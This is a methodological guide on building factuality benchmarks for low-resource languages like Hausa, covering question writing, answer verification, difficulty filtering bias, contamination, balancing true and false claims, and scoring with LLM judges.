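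Reviewers need to know the language well, but they don't have to be scholars. Chen and colleagues call their reviewers "expert quality inspectors" but recruited them for their language skills and general education, not for expertise in an academic subject. Most had at least a bachelor's degree, and those who weren't native speakers needed an advanced language certificate. While the question writers worked, reviewers and project leads met once or twice a day to discuss difficult questions. Such meetings would be particularly useful for a new team, because early misunderstandings otherwise affect hundreds of questions.

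### Writing questions with one short, stable answer

Ko and colleagues asked their question writers for facts that were settled by the end of 2023, the same cut-off as MSQA. A writer could ask for the real name of the best player in the 2023 League of Legends final, but not for the current champion. Some questions needed more precise wording. The white background of the South Korean flag stands for brightness, purity and peace-loving national spirit, so a question about its meaning has to ask for all three. Reviewers also changed questions about dates to specify whether the model had to give just the year or the month and day as well.

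Kunz's questions had to name the unit wherever there was a choice, because a Swedish *mil* is ten kilometres and an English mile is about 1.6. Hausa questions about dates may also have to name the calendar, since many speakers use the Islamic calendar for religious and family events.

Local questions can easily become trivia. One SwedishFacts question asks what brand of bicycle Stig Johansson rides in a particular race (Husqvarna). An MSQA question asks where and on what date the first congress of zemstvo doctors (employed by local councils in tsarist Russia) opened in Tver province. Most Swedes and Russians, like foreigners, can't answer these questions, so the questions don't test local knowledge.

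Instructions to question writers can make this worse. Ko and colleagues told theirs to avoid facts that are easy to find with Google and to prefer questions that require niche knowledge. Kunz instead required that a quick search in Swedish give the answer, which makes answers easier to check but doesn't ensure that anyone cares about them.

To catch obscure questions, the team can have 20 native speakers of different ages answer the questions without looking anything up. If a third of all speakers know an answer, the chance that none of the 20 know it is (2/3)²⁰, or about 0.03%. If the group is reasonably representative, a question that nobody in it can answer is almost certainly obscure, and the team can drop it or report it separately. Some obscure facts, such as the dosage of a medicine, may still be worth testing, but being unknown abroad is not enough reason to include them.

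### Checking the answers

As with SimpleQA, the best check is for a second person to answer the question without seeing the reference answer. Yandex did this for HardMultiQA, its harder Russian test, and reviewed every question its editors disagreed on. For Hausa, the second person should search in both Hausa and English and note where the sources differ.

Ko and colleagues required two to four source links per question and banned wikis such as NamuWiki, a popular Korean site. Workers from each platform then checked the other platform's questions, which eliminated 338 of the 1,501 drafts. Language technology researchers reviewed the rest and rejected another 226, leaving 938. Many of the problems they found were ambiguous questions or answers that change over time, which the crowd workers had missed. At that 62% survival rate, a team needs about 800 drafts to get 500 questions.

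Two links can lead back to the same source. A newspaper may have copied a date from Wikipedia, and the Wikipedia article may now cite the newspaper. Checkers should trace an answer back to a record, an interview or someone who was there. Hasan and colleagues began by rating websites, which is quicker. Three annotators per language rated a total of 3,181 sites, and the researchers kept only answers from the 2,080 sites rated very reliable. Annotators then corrected the individual answers using only the page that Google had cited. The whole annotation took about 1,400 hours, or little more than a minute for each question-answer pair in the final set, which is enough time to compare an answer with a page but hardly enough to check whether the page is right.

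Even a long procedure lets some errors through. Among the examples that Chen and colleagues publish is a Portuguese question about when Brazil was raised to the status of a united kingdom with Portugal. The reference answer is 1916, but the correct year is 1815. This may be only a misprint in the paper. Another question, about which Brazilian idiom expresses anger and irritation, has many right answers as published, although the published questions are abridged.

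### Controlling difficulty

A question that every model answers correctly can't help rank them. Many teams therefore try their draft questions on a few models and discard the easy questions, but this can distort the ranking. Suppose a team has 1,000 drafts and three equally good models, each of which can answer half of them. For simplicity, suppose also that whether one model can answer a question is independent of whether the others can.

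| Questions dropped | Questions left | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Those that A answers correctly | 500 | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Those that A or B answers correctly | 250 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Only those that both A and B answer correctly | 750 | 33% | 33% | 50% |

Model C does best under every filter because nobody used it to choose the questions. Real models answer many of the same questions correctly, so C's score would fall too, but usually by less. The rule in the last row is the mildest, and it can't change the order of A and B because it removes the same number of correct answers from each. Ko and colleagues used a version of it, keeping a question if at least one of four commercial models failed it.

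OpenAI used a stricter rule for IndQA, keeping a question only if most of its own strongest models (GPT-4o, o3, GPT-4.5 and, for some questions, GPT-5) failed to give an acceptable answer. It warns that this could disadvantage all its models against those of other companies. Unlike the other tests, IndQA has many questions that require reasoning and long answers. Experts wrote a list of criteria for each question, and a language model awards points for each criterion an answer meets.

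The bias can extend to related models. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) reports experiments with tests of whether one sentence implies another. The models' ranking depended on which model was used for filtering, and the filtered set could be unfairly hard for models built on the same base as the filter model. On two tests, strong filters also left all the scores between about 35% and 45%, so a few questions could change a model's rank.

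This matters for MSQA because Chen and colleagues ran every question five times on GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and ByteDance's Doubao. If a question received more than three correct answers, a person decided whether to revise it, replace it or label it as easier. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro later came first by a wide margin, ahead of newer models from all three families. Some of that lead may have arisen because the difficulty check used no Gemini model. The bias is probably smaller than in the table above, since people made the final decisions, but nobody can tell how much smaller without the discarded questions.

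Filtering also raises the share of faulty questions. If the reference answer is wrong, a good model is marked wrong, so the question stays in the set. Suppose 5% of the drafts have wrong reference answers and the filter model can answer 60% of the sound ones. After the team drops every question the model got right, 5 faulty questions and 38 sound ones remain out of every 100 drafts, so the error rate rises from 5% to about 12%. The last round of checking should therefore come after the filtering.

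Filtering is safest with models that nobody intends to rank. If that isn't possible, the team can use models from several companies, drop only the questions that all of them answer correctly, and publish the dropped questions and each model's score on them. For Hausa, there may be little reason to filter, because models still get many ordinary questions wrong in low-resource languages and the easy questions test basic knowledge.

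### What native tests found

The 21 models in MSQA differed widely. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 67.9% of the questions correctly, GPT-5.5 55.1%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 50.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 48.1%, while two models managed only 24.9%. For the models that also had scores on SimpleQA and its Chinese counterpart, Chen and colleagues compared the rankings and reported these as the most notable changes:

| Model | SimpleQA | Chinese SimpleQA | MSQA |
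|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus, thinking | 2nd | 2nd | 8th |
| Doubao 2.0 Pro, medium | – | 3rd | 7th |
| GPT-5.2, high | 7th | – | 3rd |

The fall from second to eighth place means less than it seems to, because scores in the middle of the MSQA ranking are close together. Ten models, including Qwen 3.5 Plus and the medium version of Doubao 2.0 Pro, answered between 38.3% and 41.0% of the questions correctly. The margin of error for one model is about 2.5 points, so the order within this group means little. The results still show that a high rank on SimpleQA doesn't guarantee a high rank on native questions, although the difficulty check may also have contributed to the changes in rank.

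To check whether their questions were just English facts in other languages, Chen and colleagues searched for direct English evidence for the 913 non-English questions and found it for only 43 (4.7%). A translated English test could hardly have contained most of these questions. But the search covered only evidence that was easy to find, so some of the other facts may well appear in English. In a separate experiment, translating the questions into English raised the score from 21.1 to 25.5, so models can evidently retrieve some of these facts better in English, regardless of the language they learned them in.

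The results for individual languages are less reliable, because most have only 80 to 95 questions and the sets are not equally hard. The Thai and Portuguese questions are easier on average than the Japanese ones. OpenAI warns against comparing languages on IndQA for the same reason.

The rankings reversed more clearly on KoSimpleQA. Among the largest models of each family, Llama 3.1 70B came first on the English SimpleQA and sixth on the Korean questions, while HCX SEED 14B, from the Korean company Naver, rose from eighth to first. It answered 31.6% of the Korean questions correctly, twice as many as Llama, which has five times as many parameters. Naver researchers led the project, but one of the four models used to filter the questions was Naver's, which should have put the company's models at a disadvantage. Ko and colleagues ranked only open models, so the result doesn't show how the strongest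 commercial models compare.

The reversal depends on the language of the questions as well as on knowledge about Korea. When Ko and colleagues translated the questions into English, Llama's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 27.2%, so it had learned a good deal about Korea that it failed to produce in Korean. HCX SEED's accuracy fell to 8.5%, mostly because it declined to answer 45% of the questions.

For Swedish, Kunz also found that small models with more Swedish training could compete with a much larger one. She scored each reply by how much of the reference answer it contained.

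| Model | Parameters | Score in Swedish |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 25.0% |
| AI Sweden's version of Llama 3 | 8 billion | 23.1% |
| EuroLLM 9B | 9 billion | 23.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 19.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12 billion | 19.0% |

Extra Swedish training can't fully explain this, because the original Llama 3 8B had none and still did slightly better than the larger Gemma 3 12B. The scoring method also favours long replies, which have more chances to include the right name, and Gemma 3 27B's replies tended to be short.

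The comparison between the two versions of Llama is better evidence, because the versions differ mainly in training. AI Sweden, a national research centre, had trained Llama further on Swedish, Norwegian and Danish text. The original answered 257 questions correctly and the new version 299, a small net gain of 3 percentage points. The new version answered 134 questions that the original had missed, but it missed more than a third (92) of those the original had answered correctly.

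Most of the gains were on questions about people little known abroad, such as Swedish television presenters. More surprisingly, the new version could no longer name the park in Gothenburg where the city's half marathon starts, although Swedish text must mention it often. Kunz calls such losses catastrophic forgetting. Some of the 92 losses may instead be lucky guesses that the new version didn't repeat, or correct answers that it worded differently. Still, a developer who trains a model on more Hausa text should compare its answers before and after training, question by question, because an average would hide most of the losses.

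All these findings depend on the choice of questions. The SwedishFacts result comes from questions about radio guests and sports events, and the regression on Swedish scores showed that translated MMLU was no substitute for SwedishFacts. It is unknown whether other Swedish questions, such as ones about law or local history, would show the same pattern.

### Keeping questions out of training data

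If a model has seen a question together with its answer in training, it can score well without having learned much else about the subject. Finding just the fact in the training data doesn't invalidate a question, because a model is supposed to learn facts there.

Tests based on Wikipedia have a milder form of this problem. Developers nearly always train on Wikipedia, and in a small language it may be a large part of the available text. A Hausa test written entirely from Hausa Wikipedia would mostly measure how much of that site models have memorized, and would probably overestimate their accuracy on facts that appear only in newspapers or on the radio. Reporting scores separately for each type of source would show the difference. Question writers should avoid copying sentences from the article, since a model could complete them from memory.

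Questions taken from exams and user queries may already be online. *Understand, Solve and Translate* (2025) reports a search for exact copies of its Korean maths test questions in FineWeb-2, a large open collection of web text, which found none. The paper suggests this is because the questions were extracted by hand from PDF and word-processor files, which web collections often lack. FineWeb-2 includes many smaller languages, so a Hausa team could do the same search. This search would miss reworded copies, though, and companies rarely disclose everything they train on. Yandex went further with its school and university questions. Because it controls its own model's training data, it removed matching text before training, but other companies' models may still have been trained on that text.

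Another way to check whether models have seen a test in training is to ask them to pick out the original wording of an item from five options. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) reports results from this check for 85 combinations of dataset and language. The results are rough, since the same English maths problems appeared under two dataset names and models' recognition rates for the two differed by 9.7 points on average and by up to 23 points. A high rate is reason to suspect that a model has seen the test, but a low rate doesn't rule that out.

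Withholding some of the questions gives better protection. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, keeps its live items private and publishes the method, the results and a few examples. Even then, the researchers send the items to the companies whose models they test, in some cases under standard terms of use. A team can avoid this with open models by running them on its own computers.

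A blind split is a compromise that lets everyone use one part of a test and takes the headline score from the other. The planned *Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026) covers translation and language skills in Oshindonga and Oshikwanyama, two closely related languages of Namibia. It will have 420 development items and 180 blind ones. The plan is to publish both parts and ask developers not to look at the blind items. This discourages honest teams from tuning their models to the test, but it can't stop web crawlers from collecting the blind items. *MultiLoKo* is stricter because it keeps the blind half private and runs submitted models on it in-house.

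If the split is random, it can also reveal leakage, because a model that has memorised the public questions will do worse on the secret ones. The two halves of *MultiLoKo* are less suitable for this comparison, because a lower score on the secret half could reflect its less popular topics. The halves also have to be fairly large. With 250 questions in each and an accuracy of about 40%, chance alone can produce a difference of almost 9 points, so only substantial leakage would be noticeable.

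## Collecting true and false claims in balance

True/false claims are easy to grade, but collecting enough of both kinds is hard. Fact-checkers regularly publish articles about false claims, while in many languages hardly anyone writes about claims that looked doubtful and turned out to be true.

### Why checked true claims are scarce

Fact-checkers choose claims that look wrong and could do harm, so most of their articles are about false ones. For *M4FC*, Geng, Tonglet and Gurevych (2025) gathered 4,982 articles about images from 22 fact-checking organisations in 17 countries. The claims are in ten languages, but most of the true ones are in English or Portuguese, and the Arabic ones are all false. Geng and colleagues explain that many organisations working in other languages never write about true claims. A model trained on this set could learn to label a claim false just because it is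 in Arabic.

None of the claims are in Hausa, Swahili or Yorùbá. The organisations from Kenya, Nigeria, South Sudan and the Democratic Republic of Congo contributed articles only in English and French. A Hausa team would therefore have trouble finding claims already checked in Hausa, even false ones.

*Lost in Speech* (Aristombayeva, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) uses 290 false news items from the archive of factcheck.kz, a Kazakhstani fact-checking site that publishes in Russian and Kazakh. Of these, 225 were originally in Russian and 65 in Kazakh. The team used Google Translate to put each item into the other language, and a bilingual member judged all the translations adequate. For the true items, they took 290 ordinary articles in each language from Kazakhstani news sites and matched them to the false items by topic and period.

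Without the matching, the false items might mostly be health rumours and the true ones economic news, and a model could tell them apart by topic. The two sets still differ in other ways. The true articles come from established news sites, and nobody checked them individually, while the false items are rumours and articles as they circulated. In the Kazakh version, most of the false items are machine translations while the true articles were written in Kazakh, so a model could use clumsy Kazakh as a clue that an item is false.

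A team with many sources can discard the most lopsided ones. *X-FACT* (Gupta and Srikumar, 2021) started with 85 fact-checking sites and dropped 54 because a single label accounted for more than 80% of their claims. The remaining sites still provided 31,189 claims in 25 languages. A team whose language has only one fact-checking site can't do this. Sets can also lean towards true claims, which make up three-quarters of UrduFactBench.

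### Balanced accuracy

Suppose a Hausa test has 200 false claims and 50 true ones. Model A labels every claim false. Model B correctly labels 70% of the true claims and 70% of the false ones.

| Model | True claims right | False claims right | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 of 50 | 200 of 200 | 80% | 50% |
| B | 35 of 50 | 140 of 200 | 70% | 70% |

Ordinary accuracy puts the useless model first. If *t* is the share of true claims in the test, and *a*ₜ and *a*f are a model's accuracies on true and false claims, then:

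- Accuracy = *t* × *a*ₜ + (1 − *t*) × *a*f
- Balanced accuracy = (*a*ₜ + *a*f)/2

Balanced accuracy gives both kinds of claim the same weight, however many there are of each.

This problem also occurs in practice. Aristombayeva and colleagues asked several models whether Kazakh news articles were unaltered or had false details added. One model, Qwen2.5-Omni, almost always answered that the article was unaltered. Its accuracy was 28% on a set of transcripts in which 28% of the articles were unaltered, and 83% on a set of recordings in which 85% were. Someone who saw only the accuracies might conclude that the model understood spoken Kazakh far better than written.

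Balanced accuracy doesn't make up for having too few true claims. With 50 true and 200 false claims, model B's balanced accuracy has a margin of error of about 7 points. With 125 of each, the margin would be under 6 points, and with 10 true and 240 false claims it would be more than 14. Collecting another 50 true claims would therefore reduce the margin much more than collecting another 50 false ones.

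Balanced accuracy can differ from the share of correct verdicts users get, because they may ask about many more true claims than false ones, or the reverse. It is best to also publish accuracy on true claims and accuracy on false claims separately, so that readers can calculate the accuracy for any mix of the two.

### Leaning towards "true" or "false"

A model may lean towards replying "true" or "false" to claims about facts it hasn't learned. Suppose it has learned a share *p* of the facts, and on the rest it replies "true" with probability *g*. Its accuracy is *p* + (1 − *p*)*g* on true claims and *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *g*) on false ones. Balanced accuracy, the average of the two, is *p* + (1 − *p*)/2, so the lean doesn't affect it. Accuracy on true claims minus accuracy on false ones, (1 − *p*)(2*g* − 1), measures the lean. It is positive if the model leans towards "true" and negative if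 it leans towards "false".

A model's lean towards "true" or "false" can change with the language. In *SWORD*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) took 500 facts from Wikidata, a free database in which each fact links a subject to an object through a property. For example, the property "country" links Lagos to Nigeria. They made four false versions of each fact by replacing the subject or the object, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash write the true and false versions as sentences in eight languages, none of them low-resource. Four-fifths of the statements are false, as in the Hausa example, but the paper reports accuracy separately for true and false statements. The last two columns below combine its figures.

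| Model and language | True statements accepted | False statements rejected | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, English | 80% | 72% | 74% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Korean | 88% | 27% | 39% | 58% |
| Qwen3-14B, English | 58% | 68% | 66% | 63% |
| Qwen3-14B, Korean | 22% | 77% | 66% | 49% |

In Korean, Llama accepts nearly everything, including most of the false statements. If the test had only true statements, Llama would seem to be better at Korean than at English. Qwen3-14B instead tends to reject statements in Korean, including most of the true ones. Its ordinary accuracy is the same in both languages, but its balanced accuracy is 14 points lower in Korean. In Korean, Qwen3-14B is 27 points ahead of Llama on ordinary accuracy but 8 points behind on balanced accuracy. Park and colleagues counted a reply as wrong if it was neither "true" nor "false", which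 may account for some of Qwen3-14B's errors.

Models also seem to lean towards "true" in several South African languages. In *Multi-Hall-SA*, Ralethe and Buys (2026) tested four open models on parallel statements in English, isiZulu, isiXhosa, Sepedi and Sesotho. In the African languages, the models missed 21.67% of the false statements they had caught in English, but wrongly flagged only 4.73% of the true ones. Ralethe and Buys suggest that models learn to be more sceptical in English because English training text gets more fact-checking. Models may also fall back on a default reply when they can't follow a sentence well. The default would then depend on the model, as it does for Llama and Qwen3-14B in Korean.

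A team that can see how strongly a model favours "true" over "false" for each claim can correct directly for a lean towards either answer. Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Fact-Checking*, did this with 750 true and 750 false claims in eight languages, including Arabic, Polish and Turkish. They made the false claims from a set of translated facts by replacing the correct object with a wrong one. Their main measure, AUROC, is the chance that the model favours "true" more strongly for a randomly chosen true claim than for a randomly chosen false one. A lean doesn't affect this measure because it raises or lowers all the values together. Blind guessing gives 0.5.

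Across eight models, AUROC was on average 0.046 higher in English than in the other languages. The largest gap was for Llama-3B in Arabic, where it scored 0.523, compared with 0.857 in English. A lean toward one answer can't explain this gap, because the model's outputs barely separate true Arabic claims from false ones. Yet a simple classifier that read the model's internal activations separated them well, with an AUROC of 0.871. Shifting and rotating the activations to match the English ones raised the model's own AUROC in Arabic to 0.841. This correction closed 75% of the gap on average across all the models.

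Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues also report ordinary accuracy, but they set the cutoff between "true" and "false" separately for each language, at the middle of the model's scores. Someone who simply asks the model a question doesn't get this adjustment, so they may see more errors than the published accuracy suggests.

### Making the missing claims

Swapping part of a known fact is the easiest way to get false claims, because software can make thousands of them. Choosing plausible replacements doesn't necessarily make the claims harder to reject. Park and colleagues compared replacements chosen at random with closer ones chosen through the same property, and in 59 of 80 comparisons, models were at least as good at rejecting the closer ones. The researchers think that models rely on whether a combination of names looks familiar, and that nonsensical combinations make the models' replies unstable,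 though they acknowledge that their measure of closeness is imperfect. Random swaps are still unrealistic test items, since few users would ask about them.

Ralethe and Buys started from South African government web pages about public services, which exist in all five languages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet extracted facts that appeared in both the English page and its counterpart, then changed one detail in both versions. For example, employers and employees each pay 1% of the employee's salary into the unemployment insurance fund, and the false version has 3.5%. The set has 1,750 true and 1,750 false statements per language, and each false statement has a wrong time, number, place or organisation. The best model, Gemma 3 12B, had an F1 score of 86.4 in English and between 71.3 and 78.1 in the African languages. F1 combines the share of false statements a model catches with how often it is right when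 it calls a statement false. Gemma was best at catching wrong numbers and worst at catching wrong organisations.

People can also write both kinds of claim from the same documents. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *AfrIFact*, did this for ten African languages, including Hausa, Yorùbá, Amharic and Wolof, and for English. They used two procedures:

- Health. Annotators took 93 World Health Organization documents in English and wrote three claims that each document supports, three that it refutes and three that it doesn't settle. Native speakers then translated the claims.
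- Culture and news. Annotators worked with about 200 Wikipedia and news articles in each language and wrote two claims of each kind per article, directly in that language.

Three annotators labelled each claim and usually agreed. The resulting set has more than 18,000 claims in three nearly equal groups. Without examples, most open models scored about 33% in the African languages, which is what a model would score by always giving the same label. With three examples, one for each label, AfriqueQwen-14B rose from 34% to as much as 77%. Such a large improvement suggests that the model had struggled with the task format rather than with reading the languages.

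The models in these experiments were given the document, so their scores measure faithfulness to a text. A Hausa team could still use the claims to test factuality by leaving out the documents. It would have to drop the claims that the document neither supports nor refutes, rewrite those that make no sense without the document, and check that the refuted claims are in fact false.

Multiple-choice questions can also be turned into true and false claims. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) describes a set built from professionally translated MMLU questions in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yorùbá. Each question is a sentence with a blank and four options, which yields one true statement and three false ones, so 179 questions produced 179 true and 537 false statements per language. A model that always replies "false" would be correct 75% of the time. Keeping only one randomly chosen false statement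 for each question would balance the set.

The researchers were mainly interested in what models do when a user mentions a false statement in passing. They had models respond to a student looking for study material and a professor looking for papers. The models objected to the statement in 65.3% of these replies, often only indirectly, such as by calling it an oversimplification. For four of the seven models, outright refutations were rarer in Hindi, Chinese and Yorùbá than in English. In an experiment with 300 people, only outright refutations reliably reduced English and German speakers' belief in the false statements. A model can do well on a true/false test and still leave its users misinformed, because the test requires a clear answer that the model may not give in conversation.

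| Set | Languages | Claims per language | Origin of the false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | 8, none low-resource | 500 true, 2,000 false | software swaps a name in a database fact |
| Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues | 8, none African | 750 true, 750 false | a wrong object replaces the right one |
| Ralethe and Buys | 4 South African, English | 1,750 true, 1,750 false | a language model changes one detail |
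| Azime and colleagues | 10 African, English | nearly equal thirds | people write them from documents |
| *Pushback in a Haystack* | 5, including Yorùbá | 179 true, 537 false | wrong options from exam questions |

For a Hausa test of a few hundred claims, it seems best to have people write them. The same person can write a true and a false claim about each fact, which keeps the true and false claims similar in topic and style. Fact-checking articles usually explain what is true, so if the team already has false claims from them, a writer can turn each correction into a true claim.

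### Wording that gives the answer away

Claims from different sources often differ in style, so a model may be able to guess the label from the style. Geng and colleagues used GPT-4o to write true claims by combining the correct date, place, people and event for each image. The generated claims average 109 characters, compared with 77 for real-world claims, and contain more names. A rule that labels long claims true and short ones false would probably do better than guessing.

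For this reason, Geng and colleagues warn against training models on the balanced version, but they consider it suitable for testing. Their evidence is that two models' F1 scores in English differed by at most 3 points between the original and balanced versions. This is weak evidence, because F1 changes with the proportions of true and false claims. Their view still has some merit, because a model that has never seen the test can't have learned that its long claims tend to be true. A model is more likely to use length as a cue if it gets examples from the test first, or if developers train it on similar claims.

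Aristombayeva and colleagues show how misleading such training can be. They trained two classifiers on true news articles written by people and false ones written by a language model. The classifiers were given only the text, with no sources to check it against. The researchers then had a language model rewrite 290 true Russian articles without changing the facts.

| Russian articles | Labelled false by ReMBERT | Labelled false by mDeBERTa |
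|---|---|---|
| True, original wording | 35% | 22% |
| True, rewritten by a language model | 100% | 59% |
| False, written by people | 100% | 96% |
| False, written by a language model | 99% | 89% |

ReMBERT labelled every accurate rewrite false, so it was largely detecting machine-written text. The researchers take the large gap between true and false human-written articles as evidence that the classifiers also respond to truth. They may, but the gap could also reflect differences in tone between rumours and news sites' articles. The researchers acknowledge that such differences remain.

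Before releasing a test, a team can check for these clues by training a classifier on the wording alone:

1. Divide the claims into five parts, keeping the true and false versions of the same fact in the same part. Otherwise, the classifier could learn that a claim is false because its near-copy was true.
2. Train a simple classifier on four parts and have it label the fifth. Repeat this until it has labelled every part.
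3. Calculate its balanced accuracy. With 250 true and 250 false claims, a classifier that has found no clues will rarely score above 55%.
4. If it scores higher, look at what it relies on, such as length, names, hedging words or leftover English, and rewrite the claims.

The classifier should use features such as word counts and length. A large language model could do well because it has learned the facts, which would make the result impossible to interpret.

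In an early version of this check, Gupta and Srikumar trained a classifier on the claims alone. Its F1 score, averaged over the labels, was 38.2, compared with 6.9 for always answering "false". Adding search results and details such as the claimant and date raised the score only to 41.9, so most of the performance came from the wording. On claims from sites that weren't in the training data, the wording-only score was 16.2, compared with 10.6 for always giving the most common label. The classifier seems to have learned the wording typical of particular sites. A Hausa test set that took all its false claims from one site and all its true ones from another would probably have the same problem.

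When clues turn up, the simplest remedy is to have the same people rewrite both the true and the false claims to the same length limit. Rewriting only one set is likely to create new clues.

### Half-true and unverifiable claims

Many real claims are neither completely true nor completely false. Gupta and Srikumar used seven labels: true, mostly true, partly true, mostly false, false, unverifiable and other. They labelled as partly true a claim that social security accounts for 57% of Brazil's budget, which fact-checkers had called exaggerated. A model that replies "false" is right about the figure, but one that replies "true" may be right that the share is large, so you can't tell much from either reply about what the model knows.

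The easiest way to handle half-true claims is to leave them out. Geng and colleagues excluded 27 claims labelled as mixed or unverified, which hardly matters in a set of nearly 5,000. But if a third of the available claims are half-true, leaving them out would make the test much easier than the questions users actually ask. A writer can often save a half-true claim by making it more precise. With the correct figure for Brazil's budget, a writer could easily produce one clearly true claim and one clearly false one.

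A team can also keep a third label, as Azime and colleagues did, and average the accuracies on the three groups. A model that always gives the same reply then scores 33% instead of 50%, so the results aren't directly comparable with those of a two-label test. The label "unverifiable" is also hard to apply without a document, because it depends on where the checker looked. A claim about a village near Katsina may be unverifiable for someone searching online but easy to check for someone who can phone the local council.

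A claim that is missing from a source may still be true. Park and colleagues counted a swapped statement as false if it wasn't in Wikidata, but the database is incomplete. If the entry for a Hausa singer lists only Hausa under languages spoken, the statement that she speaks English would count as false, though it may well be true. Park and colleagues reduced this risk by using only facts whose names are in Wikidata in all eight languages, which favours well-documented subjects. The risk would be greater with subjects known mainly in northern Nigeria, as their entries are likely to have more gaps.

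Changing a detail doesn't guarantee a false claim either. In one example from Ralethe and Buys, the true statement is that the Pretoria offices of SASSA, the social security agency, process applications for social grants. The false version replaces Pretoria with Durban, but offices in Durban can process applications too, so the two statements don't contradict each other. Two native speakers per language checked 500 items each, and both found fault with about 8% of them. But they were told to confirm that the altered statement contained exactly one change of the intended type, not that it was false.

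True claims mislabelled as false lower the scores of the most accurate models. If 10% of the claims labelled false are true, a model that judges every claim correctly scores only 90% on them, while a model that calls every claim false scores 100%.

A claim's absence from a source is good evidence that it is false only when the source is complete or when there can be only one answer. Nigeria has 36 states, and a full list of them shows that Zaria isn't one. A person has only one year of birth, so a reliable record of 1962 rules out 1965. But a list of the languages someone speaks, the places where an agency has offices or the foods people eat at a festival may be incomplete. For claims like these, the team should require a source that contradicts the false claim, or agreement among several people who would know. If it can't get either, it should drop the claim, even if it sounds unlikely.

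## Scoring the answers and stating the uncertainty

Open-ended questions are harder to grade in languages where names change their endings, spelling varies and models switch to English. Even with perfect grading, a score from 100 questions can easily be off by 8 or 9 points.

### Three ways to match an answer

One example is an Icelandic question about which city Jón Sigurðsson, the leader of Iceland's independence movement, moved to as a student. The reference answer is *Kaupmannahöfn* (Copenhagen). Exact match counts a reply as correct only if it is identical to the reference answer, usually ignoring capitals and punctuation. Word recall is the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the reply. An LLM judge classifies whether the reply and the reference answer mean the same thing.

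| Reply | Exact match | Word recall | LLM judge with good Icelandic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaupmannahöfn | right | 100% | right |
| Til Kaupmannahafnar ("to Copenhagen") | wrong | 0% | right |
| Kaupmannahofn (typed without the dots) | wrong | 0% | right |
| Copenhagen | wrong | 0% | depends on the rules |
| Ósló, ekki Kaupmannahöfn ("Oslo, not Copenhagen") | wrong | 100% | wrong |

Icelandic grammar requires the different ending after "to", so neither of the simpler methods gives credit to a model that replies with a natural phrase. The last reply gets full credit for word recall because it contains the correct name, even though the model rejects that name as the answer.

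A list of accepted forms solves some of these problems, but it gets long in languages where words take many endings. Standard Yorùbá spelling uses accents and dots, which the NaijaFacts reference answer "Odun 15 si 49" lacks, so a model that answered "Ọdún 15 sí 49" would fail exact match. Software can remove the marks from both answers before comparing them, but then the Yorùbá words for husband, hoe and vehicle all become *oko*.

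A factuality test should probably accept "Copenhagen" as a true answer even though the reply was in the wrong language, and record the language error separately. Chen and colleagues told the judge for MSQA to accept inflected forms, spelling variants, translated names and transliterations that clearly refer to the same thing.

### The scoring failure in SwedishFacts

Kunz reported exact match, word recall and F1 for SwedishFacts. F1 combines recall with the share of the reply's words that appear in the reference answer, so it is lower for long replies.

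| Model and language of the questions | Exact match | F1 | Word recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, Swedish | 0.0% | 9.9% | 25.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, Swedish | 0.1% | 4.0% | 19.9% |
| AI Sweden's version of Llama, Swedish | 0.0% | 4.8% | 23.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, English | 0.0% | 2.9% | 21.2% |
| AI Sweden's version of Llama, English | 0.0% | 3.0% | 13.0% |

Exact match doesn't work here because the models Kunz tested rarely gave only the reference answer, even though she asked for short answers. She used recall instead, which she considered easier to interpret and reproduce than an LLM judge's verdicts.

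AI Sweden's model scored 10 points lower when the questions were in English, but that drop can't be used to estimate a language effect. Its developers had trained it to follow instructions only in Swedish, so it replied to the English questions in Swedish, and the scoring software compared those replies with English reference answers. If the reference answer was "drums", the Swedish word *trummor* got no credit. The model could still score when the answer was a name spelled the same way in both languages.

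Word recall favours long replies. For example, when Kunz asked in Swedish about Sven-Göran Eriksson's occupation, Llama 3 8B correctly replied that he was a football coach. It then listed teams he had supposedly coached, including Leeds United, Aston Villa and Germany, none of which he managed. The reply counted as right. This is defensible because the question was only about his occupation, and a judge following Chen and colleagues' rules would also accept the reply, but the score overstates how much of the model's text is true. A team can ask the judge to flag false additions separately and to reject replies that list several candidates without choosing one.

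### How well LLM judges agree with native speakers

The most reassuring evidence on model judges comes from MSQA. Chen and colleagues had people grade 600 replies in nine languages, and the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave the same verdict on 98.0% of them. Agreement was lowest in Malay, at 95.5% (64 of 67 replies), though with so small a sample the true rate could be anywhere from about 88% to 98%. The judge was no less accurate on Gemini's own replies than on other models'. However, all nine languages have more text available than Hausa, and the judge only had to check whether a reply contained a short reference answer.

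An LLM judge did much worse in Igbo. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain customs and proverbs in two to four sentences. Gemini 2.0 Flash and a native-speaking linguist both graded 1,238 of these explanations on a scale from 0 to 2. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), was 0.83 for language quality but below 0.12 for factual accuracy. Gemini accepted many explanations that the linguist considered false.

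Only one linguist graded the explanations, so the judge's errors can't be separated from that person's strictness. Kappa also tends to be low when nearly all the human grades are the same, and the linguist considered very few explanations correct. Even so, the contrast with MSQA is large. The judge was older and Igbo has less text, but the task probably mattered too. Comparing a reply with a short reference answer requires less knowledge of Igbo culture than assessing an explanation, which is a good reason to use short-answer questions in languages where judges are weak.

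Other recent studies of African languages also tested harder or different tasks:

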